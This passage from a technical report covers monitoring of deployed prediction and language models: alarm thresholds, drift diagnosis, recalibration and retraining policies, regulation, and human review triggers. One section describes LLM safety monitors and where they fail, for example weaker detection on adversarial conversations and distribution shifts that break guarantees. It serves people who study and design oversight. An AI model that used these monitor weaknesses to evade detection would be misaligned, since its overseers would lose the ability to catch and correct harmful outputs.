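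This can happen without bad faith. Xu disclosed choosing the main test in the mortgage study only after seeing results. Setting thresholds before launch also protects the statistical guarantees. The limit on false alarms in the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas would no longer hold if the team adjusted the tolerance to fit the data. A team that has already agreed on its response also doesn't have to argue about it while the model is giving bad forecasts.

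Critics may object that a list written before launch covers only the failures its authors imagined. Two of the four charts in Franck and colleagues' image test missed a real fault for this reason. Conditions also change quickly for language models. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that standards produced today will probably be inadequate within a year.

Another objection is that people can game thresholds. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being informative once people are under pressure to control it. For example, a company with a limit on complaints about its chatbot could meet that limit by making the complaint button harder to find. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. A team may set a precise limit on response time and none on harmful advice because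 only response time is easy to measure.

Fixed thresholds can also seem more precise than they are. A single bad day that takes a bank from four exceedances to five raises its multiplier by 13%. In a hospital, a tolerance of three points may have started as a compromise between a surgeon who wanted two and a manager who wanted five. Once it is in a policy document, people may treat 2.9 as safe and 3.1 as dangerous.

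Two levels of response reduce this last problem. Crossing the lower limit leads to a quick check, and only crossing the upper one triggers a costly action. In the earlier cost example, suppose the team uses the sensitive setting but begins each investigation with a quick check that costs 3 units and dismisses nine in ten false alarms. The four false alarms then cost 12 units for the checks and 8 for the 0.4 full investigations that remain, and the two weeks of drift cost 20. The total is 40, compared with 70 for the best single limit. The saving depends on the quality of the check. If it wrongly dismissed half of the real drifts and the team needed the middle setting as a backup, the average delay would be four weeks and the backup's false alarms would cost another 10, bringing the total back to 70.

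For failures that nobody foresaw, a team can set a process in advance instead of a threshold. Its rules might require an independent review within a week of any serious failure that is not on the list. Similarly, under the Basel rules, the supervisor can consider banning a model in the amber zone, before it reaches ten exceedances, if it has severe problems with its basic integrity. Such a clause relies on judgment, which fixed thresholds were supposed to limit. It is safer if it lets people act earlier than the thresholds require but never lets them ignore an alarm.

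If a limit turns out to be wrong, the team records the new limit, the reason and the date, and applies the new limit only to cases that arrive afterwards. Someone who is not responsible for the model should approve the change, and the team should still follow up any alarm already raised under the old limit. In the United States, makers of medical devices can also agree in advance with the regulator, the FDA, on some future changes to the model itself. Repeated revisions can still gradually lower the standard, as can a baseline that resets with every update. To detect this, the team can apply its original limits to the current data once a year and report how many alarms they would have raised.

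The objection about gaming is the hardest to answer, because people can aim at any published limit. Other fields could partly address it by adopting Basel's treatment of missing data. A chatbot company could count an ungraded conversation in its random sample as a failure. It could also track a second measure that doesn't affect developers' bonuses and compare it with the one that does. If complaints fall but a random sample of conversations shows no improvement, the complaint figure is probably no longer informative.

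On balance, setting thresholds before launch is still better than having none, though the objections are good reasons to write them carefully. A team that sets no limit in advance still has to choose one when the results arrive. It will be just as uncertain about the right number, and it will be under more pressure and have a stake in the answer.

### What the rules require in December 2026

*Article 9* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to test high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit decisions, before putting them on the market. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose, but they choose the numbers themselves. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't set a figure for this.

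The European Commission's *Article 72* covers monitoring after launch. Providers must collect and analyze data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Article 9 then requires them to use these data when they reassess the risks. Neither article requires providers to use the thresholds from the launch test as alarm limits afterwards, though a provider could sensibly do so. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, and these may be more specific.

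Most of these duties do not yet apply. The amending law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements. According to the Institute's *Article 113*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, interprets the monitoring duty itself as having applied to some of the product-related systems since 2 August 2026. Even if this is right, the duty may have little effect for now, because the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check are not yet in force.

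The safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued in 2025 set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, and tie stronger safeguards to them. These thresholds concern what a model can do, which developers test mainly before release. The policies set no numerical limits on how far calibration may drift or how often severe failures may occur in use.

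In April 2026, three US banking agencies replaced a 2011 framework on models with new guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. It refers to performance thresholds that each bank sets for itself, without specifying any numbers or deadlines. If errors persistently fall outside those thresholds, adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model "may be warranted".

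The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank only for departing from it, although they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents because these are new and changing quickly, and they expect banks to determine the controls for them through their own risk management. A large US bank may therefore have to count exceedances for its trading model under a binding rule, while choosing its own thresholds for the model that scores loan applicants and deciding whether to set any for its chatbot.

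## Recalibrating, retraining or withdrawing the model

The team has to find out what caused an alarm before it changes the model. A data feed may have broken, the mix of patients may have changed, treatment may have improved, or the month may have been unusual by chance.

### Finding the cause

The quickest checks are of the input data. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes common faults in the systems that supply a model's data, such as a program that switches from kilograms to grams. These faults often go unnoticed because a model that receives the wrong units still returns a number. Retraining would be a mistake here, because the new model would learn from a mixture of kilograms and grams and would be wrong again once someone fixed the fault.

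A team can look for such a fault by running the current model on stored inputs from launch and checking that it returns the same forecasts as before. The team can also compare each input's range and share of missing values with those at launch, and it needs to do the same for the labels.

If the data are sound, the next possibility is a false alarm. A team can't check for one using the cases that triggered the alarm, because those are the ones that looked unusual, so it should measure the model again on cases that arrive afterwards. If the alarm was false, the new cases will usually look normal, though waiting for them prolongs any real problem.

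The remaining possible causes are a change in the mix of cases or in how their features relate to outcomes. Comparing forecasts with outcomes among similar patients can distinguish them. Suppose a surgical model forecasts an 8% death rate and 5% of patients die. If the whole gap comes from patients over 80, whose share has grown from 5% to 30%, the model overestimates their risk by ten points. It may have made the same error at launch, when it would have raised the average forecast by only half a point. If the gap has opened in every age group, the relation between features and deaths has probably changed.

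### How WATCH separates mild shifts from harmful ones

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, automate this last comparison with two betting scores like those described earlier:

1. When a label arrives, the program measures how far the prediction missed and ranks that miss among earlier ones. Like PITMonitor, it bets that the ranks are not evenly spread.
2. A separate score uses only the inputs. It tests whether new cases lie unusually far from the most similar earlier ones.
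3. When the input score passes a threshold, the program trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. It then gives more weight to the earlier cases that resemble the new ones. If the new patients are mostly young, the misses for earlier young patients count most.
4. The bets on prediction errors continue with these weights, so a change in the mix of patients no longer counts as evidence if the weights account for it.

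The combination of scores suggests a cause. The examples in the table come from Prinster and colleagues and describe a model that predicts sepsis from age.

| Score for errors | Score for inputs | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Change | A mild shift that reweighting can handle | More young adults, whom the model knows well |
| Alarm | Change | New cases too unlike the old ones | Patients much older than those in the training data |
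| Alarm | No change | A new relation between features and outcomes | A microbe that is especially severe in children |

In a test on medical spending data, the mix of people changed after 500 cases in a way that made prediction easier. An unweighted monitor still raised an alarm, while WATCH did not. In another test, Prinster and colleagues brightened photographs. WATCH raised no alarm at the two milder levels but did at the most severe, when only 30% of the images were unaltered.

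When both methods had a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, WATCH also detected harmful changes sooner than Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with a tolerance of zero. On three datasets, WATCH raised an alarm an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases after the change, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for the other test. When both methods instead controlled the average run length, the gap was much smaller, and on one dataset it disappeared. WATCH also responds to any change in the errors that its weights can't explain, whether or not the change causes harm beyond a tolerance.

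The diagnosis suggests a cause to investigate but doesn't confirm it. If the mix of patients and the effect of treatment change together, both scores rise and the table points only to unfamiliar patients. A feed that switched from kilograms to grams would look the same, which is another reason to check the data first. The published curves for the three diagnoses are averages over 200 runs, so they don't show how often a single run would point to the wrong cause. Prinster and colleagues corrected their general theorem, which lacked an assumption in the first four versions of the paper, but the monitor they tested satisfies that assumption.

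### From a one-number correction to a new model

The possible responses, up to full retraining, can be ordered by how much they can repair. Each one needs more data and carries more risk than the one before it.

| Response | What changes | What it can repair | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | The overall level of the forecasts | Forecasts that are too high or too low on average | A few dozen recent events |
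| Intercept and slope | The level and the spread | Forecasts that are also too extreme or too cautious | More events, including some at high and low forecasts |
| Partial refit | One part of the model | A changed relation in that part | Enough cases from the affected group |
| Full retraining | The whole model | A wrong ranking of cases | Often as much data as the original model |
| Rollback | The version in use | A faulty update | A stored version whose inputs still work |

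An intercept shift multiplies the odds of every forecast by the same number. If a model's average forecast is 10% but the event occurs in 6% of cases, that number is about

(0.06 / 0.94) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.57

A forecast of 30% has odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 0.57 gives odds of 0.25, which is a probability of about 20%.

This calculation is only approximate when forecasts differ between patients. If 80% of patients have a forecast of 5% and the rest have 30%, multiplying the odds by 0.57 lowers the average forecast to 6.3% instead of the intended 6%. Software therefore searches for the multiplier that gives the right average, which here is 0.54. It moves the 30% forecast to 19%.

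Chance affects the correction too. With 1,000 patients and 60 events, the 95% range for the multiplier runs from about 0.44 to 0.75, so the 30% forecast could reasonably move to anywhere between 16% and 24%. With 100 patients and six events, the range includes 1, so the team can't be sure any correction is needed.

Adding a slope changes the spread of the forecasts. A slope of 0.5 with no intercept shift turns forecasts of 10% and 90% into 25% and 75%. If the log-odds of the forecasts have a standard deviation of 1, the same 60 events would give a margin of error on the slope of roughly 0.27 either way. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, fits a step function that never decreases as the forecast rises. It can correct a bent calibration curve but is more likely to fit noise.

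None of these corrections can repair a wrong ranking. If the model gives patient A a higher risk than patient B when B is in more danger, the correction will not move A below B. They can't repair an isolated tail failure either. In the earlier example, 100 patients with a rare gene variant had a forecast of 0.1% and a true risk of 10%. An intercept shift large enough to correct their forecasts would multiply everyone's odds by 111, raising a correct forecast of 1% to 53%.

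A partial refit can target the group that changed. *DriftGuard* (2026) applies this to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. When a change affects one group of devices, its method retrains only that group's local parameters. It retrains the whole model only after a large drop in overall accuracy. In one image test with 30 time steps, it retrained the whole model once, compared with 13 times for the strongest competing method. Across all tests, it reduced the total resources used for retraining by up to 83%, with similar or better accuracy.

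Another compromise keeps the old model and adds a new one. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, did this for kidney injury, using hospital records of 141,696 patients. They trained one model on 2010 and 2011 data and adapted it to a later year, then trained a second on the later year alone and combined the two forecasts with logistic regression. The combination ranked patients better than the second model alone in every comparison. The old data helped because each later year had only 171 to 241 severe cases, against 28,306 possible features. But they split each year's patients at random for training and testing. A hospital can't train on a year's patients before that year is over, so the gains in use would probably be smaller.

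A team that fully retrains a model has to decide how much old data to keep. Jenkins and colleagues note that researchers usually either add new data to the old or use only recent data, and that neither choice is likely to be best. One alternative, temporal recalibration, fits the model to all the data, then uses only recent patients to set the overall level of risk. This suits a disease whose survival rate is improving while its risk factors stay the same.

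Rolling back to an earlier version of the model needs no new labels and can take minutes. For example, Nigenda and colleagues note that reverting the deployment may be the fastest remedy after an alert about a wrong number of input columns. Rollback works when a recent change to the model or its software caused the fault, but not when the world has changed, because the earlier version is even more out of date. A company that uses a provider's language model can return to an earlier version only if the provider still offers it. Otherwise the company needs a simpler fallback, such as using a fixed rule or making no forecast.

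### Self-updating models in New York

The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of the lower steps. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used records of 34,912 patients at Northwell Health, a group of New York hospitals. The researchers built three models of 28-day survival with data from the first weeks of the pandemic: a custom linear model, a logistic regression and a set of boosted decision trees. They then simulated two years of use on 25,677 later patients.

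The share of patients who died fell from 23% in the early period to 11% in the later one. The linear model's AUC barely changed, at 0.772 on early patients from a hospital left out of training and 0.758 on later patients. Its integrated calibration index, the average gap between predicted risk and the observed risk estimated with a smooth curve, rose from 0.047 to 0.119.

After every 500 new patients, the updating program calculated the index for the most recent 2,000. If the index exceeded 0.03, the program updated the model using those 2,000 patients. The new version came into use 28 days later, because the patients' outcomes would not have been known sooner. At an average of 36 patients a day, the program ran a check about every two weeks, and each check covered about eight weeks of patients.

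| Update method | Calibration error, linear model | AUC, linear model | Calibration error, trees | AUC, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.758 | 0.109 | 0.762 |
| Intercept only | 0.021 | 0.753 | 0.015 | 0.759 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.755 | 0.016 | 0.759 |
| Refit, same predictors | 0.014 | 0.749 | 0.015 | 0.749 |
| Refit, new choice of predictors | 0.019 | 0.758 | 0.017 | 0.736 |

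Changing only the intercept removed more than 80% of the calibration error, which suggests that the risk of death had fallen by a similar factor for most patients. Refitting added little and made the trees worse at ranking patients. The researchers chose to update the intercept and slope for the two regression models and only the intercept for the trees.

They also calculated net benefit, which for a treatment threshold t is

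correct alerts per patient − false alerts per patient × t / (1 − t)

In the net benefit calculation, one correct alert offsets four false ones at a threshold of 20%. Without updates, all three models had a negative net benefit over a wide range of thresholds. Doctors who followed them would have done worse than doctors who ignored them, so withdrawing the models would have been better than using them without updates. With updates, net benefit was generally positive.

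The figures are probably somewhat too favourable. The researchers chose the window and the threshold by rerunning the simulation on data up to November 2021, which covers most of the test period. They also calculated overall calibration error by pooling all the later patients, so overestimates in one wave could offset underestimates in another. Neither problem could plausibly account for the drop from 0.119 to 0.021.

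### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

A team can update a model at fixed intervals, as the developers of the cardiovascular score QRISK do every year, or wait for a trigger. Amazon engineers argued for triggers in 2022, saying that retraining too often is expensive, retraining too seldom gives poor predictions, and monitoring can show when to retrain. More recent experiments suggest the choice is less simple.

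*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two approaches in 3,933 runs. In the main test, the relation between features and outcomes changed halfway through a stream of 10,000 cases, and each policy could retrain a simple linear model at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives the accuracy after the change for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Alternating conditions |
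|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when errors pass a limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when ADWIN detects drift | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule won clearly after sudden and gradual changes. The triggers did better when conditions alternated, but that difference could be due to chance.

The error limit failed because it used most of its retrainings before anything had changed. It triggered when the error rate over the last 200 cases exceeded 27%, while the normal rate was about 23.8%. The standard error for 200 cases is three percentage points, so an unchanged model would exceed the limit in about one check in seven, and repeated checks make a false alarm likely. Dasari's result is strong evidence against a badly set trigger, but much weaker evidence against one that properly limits false alarms.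 ADWIN had the opposite problem and used only 30% of its retrainings after a gradual change.

Delays in training and release can also reduce the number of updates. If the schedule calls for a new model every 500 cases but training and releasing one takes 520, the team will miss every second date and get half the updates it planned. Dasari also tested models that adjusted themselves slightly after every case, and found that no retraining policy was meaningfully better for them than never retraining. But the labels arrived immediately, which they don't in lending or most of medicine.

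Triggered retraining has its clearest advantage over scheduled retraining when the data stream does not change. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a triggered loop never retrained on an unchanged stream, while a schedule retrained three times. The loop reacted late to harmful drift, and its total cost was higher than the schedule's for two of the three kinds of drift tested. When the comparison included a real cost for retraining, those two differences were no longer detectable, and the loop had a lower total cost for the third kind and for the unchanged stream.

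In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) tested a rule that recalibrates a model after moderate drift if its calibration is poor, and retrains it after severe drift. They used 1.35 million loans from 2010 to 2018 and counted each recalibration as 1 unit of cost and each retraining as 5.

| Policy | Average AUC | Average ECE | Total cost |
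|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Triggered updates | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

The triggered policy kept most of the improvement in ranking at about a quarter of the cost of yearly retraining, but its calibration was barely better than with no updates. Rahman and Tabassum had picked its thresholds to keep performance steady from year to year, which is a doubtful goal if performance stays poor. A cheaper version with one fewer recalibration had a better average ECE, at 0.026. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the thresholds using the same nine years. In addition, a loan can take several years to default, so a bank often wouldn't have the previous year's outcomes in time.

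Whether retraining is worth its cost depends on how many errors it prevents. Suppose retraining costs as much as 2,000 wrong answers, and the model handles 10,000 cases a month. If the new model is one percentage point more accurate, it prevents 100 errors a month and takes 20 months to pay for itself. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, turn this into a limit on the number of retrainings worth doing:

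T − √(α / L)

T is the number of periods ahead, α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in one period wrong, and L is the most that one extra period of newer data can change the error rate. In the example, α is 0.2. If L is 0.01 and the team plans for five months, the limit is 5 − √20, or about 0.5. Since this is below 1, the team shouldn't retrain in that time.

Regol and colleagues also built a method that forecasts the accuracy of the current model and its possible replacements, and retrains only if the expected saving is large enough. It had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets. On electricity prices, a drift detector triggered one retraining on average, regardless of the cost of retraining. The new method averaged 0.1 retrainings when that cost was high and 2.5 when it was low. It still retrained too rarely in the low-cost case, where a perfect forecaster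 would have retrained 5.6 times.

A reasonable policy is to schedule updates that take little effort and to require evidence of harm before making those that take much more. The monitor should run in either case, since otherwise a change that comes the day after a scheduled update could go unaddressed until the next one.

### How an update can make things worse

The most common danger is retraining on too little new data. In Dasari's tests on real loans, models that learned from every case reached 71.5% accuracy without retraining and 70.2% with scheduled retraining. Accuracy was lower because each full retraining on a small recent sample discarded what the model had already learned. The New York trees also became worse at ranking patients when the program chose new predictors using data from 2,000 patients.

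Retraining can also fit a model to a temporary shock. Nigenda and colleagues note that a forecast of holiday rentals from before a pandemic would fail during it. Likewise, a model retrained on lockdown bookings would fail when travel resumed. Even recalibration can fit noise. In Rahman and Tabassum's study, yearly recalibration improved the average ECE, but performance varied more from year to year than it did with no updates. Keeping the earlier version lets the team restore it if the earlier conditions return.

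Even the simplest update, an intercept shift, can be wrong when treatment has altered the outcomes. In the earlier sepsis example, it would lower the treated patients' forecasts from 40% to 10%. If doctors then stopped treating such patients, 40% would go into shock, the monitor would sound an alarm, and the next update would raise the forecasts again.

A replacement model can reduce average harm while making severe mistakes more common. Over 100,000 conversations, for example, a chatbot might make 2,000 ordinary mistakes and five severe ones, while its replacement makes 1,000 ordinary mistakes and 20 severe ones. If a severe mistake counts 50 times as much as an ordinary one, total harm falls from 2,250 to 2,000, although severe mistakes have quadrupled. A team that tests only the average would approve the replacement. The rate of severe mistakes therefore needs its own limit, which improvements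 elsewhere cannot offset.

Finally, if a team restarts the monitor's score, window and baseline with every new version of the model, the monitor may never accumulate enough evidence to detect a problem. The invented clinic needed about 28 days to detect its change in event rate. If it retrained the model and restarted the monitor every week, it would probably never detect a problem that the updates failed to fix. Restarting also weakens the limit on false alarms, because a 5% chance of a false alarm for each version becomes about a 40% chance of at least one over ten versions.

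Jenkins and colleagues suggest validating the whole updating system instead of each version. The team scores every forecast before using its outcome in an update, and keeps one continuous record across all versions. A calibration CUSUM chart can run this way, as Feng and colleagues' did on models that kept learning. The team can also keep a separate record for the current version.

### Testing the replacement

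A replacement should pass a test on cases that were not used to train it, to choose between candidates or to set the correction. These cases should also be more recent than the training data, because a random split of the same months doesn't test whether the model will work in the next one.

Running the old and new models on the same cases gives a more precise comparison than running them on separate groups. Suppose the old model is wrong in 150 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 130. With separate groups of 1,000, the difference of 20 would have a standard error of about 15.5, so it could easily be chance. With the same cases, the models might share 100 errors, leaving 50 made only by the old model and 30 only by the new one. The standard error would then be about nine, making the evidence of improvement stronger.

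During such a trial, users normally see only the old model's output. This protects them from a bad replacement, but the trial then doesn't show how they would react to the new forecasts. A sepsis model with better forecasts could still lead to worse care if it sent so many alerts that nurses began to ignore them.

A staged release first gives the updated model to a small share of users, with people checking some of the outputs, and expands only if the results stay within preset limits. This reduces the harm from a bad update but can't rule out rare failures. If 1% of 100,000 conversations go to the new model and none ends in a severe failure, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 300 failures per 100,000 conversations after full release. The old version should therefore stay available well after the last stage.

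### Changes the FDA approves in advance

Updating a medical device in the United States can require a new application to the FDA, which discourages frequent small corrections. A manufacturer can instead describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, submitted as part of its application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024.

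Yoo (2025) explains in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* that a plan has three parts: a list of the planned modifications, a description of how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, evaluate and release each update, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. A hypothetical plan for a sepsis model might allow a new intercept and slope once a year, fitted to at least 200 recent sepsis cases. It might also require a test on later patients to show that calibration improves and that no patient group does worse than a stated limit. A change outside the plan, such as adding a new laboratory test as a predictor, could still need a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether one is needed.

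The guidance is not binding, but the plans have a basis in law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer with an approved device does not have to submit another application for a change that follows the plan, provided the device remains safe and effective. Plans include performance requirements and rules on labeling or notifying people of changes.

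This arrangement suits recalibration well because a manufacturer can specify the method before knowing the numbers, but it works poorly for unforeseen failures, whose remedies can't be listed in advance. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices did not use such plans between 2023 and 2025. The first final guidance came out only in December 2024, which may explain part of the low use.

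## Adding human review when a threshold is crossed

Human review is often the fastest response to an alarm, because it needs no new model or training data. A case-level trigger sends a single output to a reviewer because that output looks risky. When the evidence suggests that the model itself has become worse, a model-level trigger has reviewers check all outputs, or a larger sample of them, until the metric recovers.

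A model-level trigger can work by tightening the case-level trigger so that more cases go to human review. Suppose an online pharmacy's language model gives 10,000 answers a day, and a second program scores each answer for risk from 0 to 100. Reviewers check the answers that score above 80, which is 2% of them, or 200 a day. The pharmacy also keeps an e-process on a random sample of answers. If the e-process reaches its limit, the cutoff drops to 60, and reviewers check 5% of answers, or 500 a day.

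Lowering the risk-score cutoff for human review helps only if the score still ranks bad answers near the top. If the model has started making mistakes that get low risk scores, a lower cutoff adds work without catching those mistakes. Reviewers then have to check every answer or a large random sample.

For AI that takes actions, a model-level trigger can also end the system's permission to act without human approval. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy for medical AI. At one level a clinician must approve each action, and at the next the system acts within set bounds without approval for each case. They suggest downgrading a system when the conditions that justified its level no longer hold. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists conditions that a hospital could specify before launch as reasons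 to reassess a model, including worse calibration, more false positives and clinically important missed cases. Both papers offer proposals and do not test whether such triggers protect patients.

### A threshold on each answer

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) studied case-level triggers that act while a language model is still writing. A separate model, the verifier, reads the answer so far and estimates the probability that it is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a limit. The system can then stop writing, use a stronger verifier or call in a human reviewer.

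The team sets the limit using n earlier answers that it knows to be safe. It chooses the most sensitive limit that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ accepted false alarm rate

where k is the number of those safe answers that would have set off the alarm at any point. With 999 safe answers and an accepted rate of 5%, k can be at most 49. This keeps the false alarm rate within 5% on average over the samples the team might have drawn. A team that wants 95% confidence in the limit it actually gets has to be stricter, and could allow only about 35.

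Because k counts an answer if any step in it sets off the alarm, the limit already accounts for repeated checks within an answer, so a simple rule can work here. A team can collect thousands of finished answers and see how often each limit would have been crossed. A model-level monitor still needs a method designed for checks that repeat indefinitely, because a team can't collect thousands of complete deployments of the same model.

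Schirmer and colleagues compared the simple limit with two versions of a method called e-valuator, which trains a classifier for every step and combines the results into an e-process. On mathematics problems, the simple limit caught wrong solutions about halfway through. The e-valuator versions caught somewhat more, but much later. One version also exceeded its permitted false alarm rate on a small model's solutions when that rate was set at 5% or 10%. An e-process has an exact guarantee only if the team knows how the scores of safe answers are distributed, and here the method had to estimate this from data.

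The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of alarm rule. The monitors caught nearly all harmful answers in one dataset with a verifier trained for the task, but fewer than 80% with a general-purpose verifier on conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies. The writing model's own word probabilities take less compute to obtain, but they did worse still. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, they caught around half of a small model's wrong solutions, while the external verifier caught more than 90%.

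The guarantee also assumes that new answers resemble the ones used to set the limit, so a distribution shift can break it. A 5% false alarm rate is high for a busy service. If 20 of 10,000 answers are unsafe and the monitor catches 80% of them, reviewers receive 16 unsafe answers and about 499 safe ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a monitor can rank outputs well and still give no usable alerts when the team allows few false alarms.

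### Five models check a sixth

Hospitals usually can't see inside a commercial AI product, so Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) at Stanford built a monitor that needs only the product's outputs. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* applies it to an FDA-cleared model that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The group trained five other models, with different designs, on 18,370 public scans to do the same task. For each new patient, the monitor counts how many of the five agree with the commercial model, without needing a label for that patient.

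The researchers tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from their own institution.

| | Commercial model right | Commercial model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

At least one of the five disagreed with the commercial model on 454 of its 592 errors (77%). The other 138 errors mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that looked like bleeding. On these scans, full agreement would have given a radiologist more confidence in a wrong answer.

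Closer review of every scan with any disagreement would have covered 1,302 scans, or 45% of the total, so the researchers set narrower triggers. The monitor flagged a scan if the commercial model reported a bleed and no more than two of the five agreed, or if the model reported no bleed and none of the five agreed.

They then resampled the data to imitate hospital departments where bleeds are more or less common. The accuracy gains in the table are relative, so a 10% gain would raise accuracy from 80% to 88%. A false alarm is a flagged scan that the commercial model got right.

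| Patients with a bleed | Gain, "bleed" reported | False alarms, "bleed" reported | Gain, "no bleed" reported | False alarms, "no bleed" reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

These gains are upper limits because the calculation assumes that radiologists correct every flagged error and never change a right answer to a wrong one.

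Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, conclude that where bleeds are rare, false alarms often outweigh the gains from flagging "no bleed" reports. That conclusion depends on how heavily a missed bleed is weighed against an unnecessary review. At 5% prevalence, 98% of the commercial model's "no bleed" reports were already correct, and the figures imply roughly 14 unnecessary reviews for every four missed bleeds found. A missed bleed can kill and a second look takes minutes, so a hospital could reasonably accept that trade. The policy brief also reports that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race, so it would protect some patients less than others.

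The agreement counts could also be used for a model-level trigger. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking them by day, week or month, because a change could indicate new scanners or different patients, though they did not test this. When this trigger fires, a hospital could tighten the case-level trigger by also flagging "no bleed" reports that only one or two of the five models support.

### When reviewers can't keep up

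Suppose the pharmacy's model-level alarm sounds and 500 answers a day go to reviewers, who can handle only 200. The other 300 must wait or go out unread. If they wait, the backlog after ten days is 3,000 answers, or 15 days of work. If they go out unread and reviewers pick their 200 at random, 60% of the errors in the flagged answers reach customers. The pharmacy should decide before launch which kinds of answer must wait for review, such as advice on a drug dose, and which can go out unread, such as a reply about opening hours.

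The order of review matters a great deal. The expected harm of an answer is the chance that it is wrong times the harm it would cause if wrong. The table divides the 500 invented answers into three kinds, with harm in arbitrary units.

| Subject | Answers a day | Chance of error | Harm per error | Expected harm per answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 50 | 2% | 500 | 10 | 500 |
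| Side effects | 150 | 4% | 25 | 1 | 150 |
| Deliveries | 300 | 6% | 5 | 0.3 | 90 |

If reviewers correct every error they see, checking 200 answers at random prevents 296 of the 740 units of harm. Checking the answers with the highest expected harm first prevents 650. Checking the answers most likely to be wrong first prevents only 60, because reviewers then spend the whole day on deliveries. A case-level trigger that sorts answers only by the chance of error can therefore be worse than random selection.

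This ranking relies on estimated error rates, which may no longer be right after a model-level alarm. If reviewers never read the answers about deliveries, they won't notice when those answers become dangerous. The pharmacy could reserve 20 of the 200 daily reviews for answers chosen at random from the whole service, which would lose at most 20 of the 650 units.

More reviewers would help, but reviewing 500 answers a day at three minutes each takes 25 hours of work, and hospitals often can't spare that time. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes the argument that rushed clinicians, especially in poorly funded settings, have little capacity for careful oversight. The proposed short-term remedy is to give them clear, limited reviewing duties, with training and support.

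### Whether reviewers notice the errors

Reviewers with enough time can still miss problems. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians classify heart sounds with help from an AI that increasingly malfunctioned. Neely (2026) gives the figures in *A human in the loop is not a control*. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% as the AI's reliability dropped from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. Only 12.5% of the physicians said without being asked that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

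Some of the physicians had to give their own classification before seeing the AI's. People often propose this technique, called cognitive forcing, to reduce deference to AI. In the last round, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. With 48 physicians in total, the difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the technique helps.

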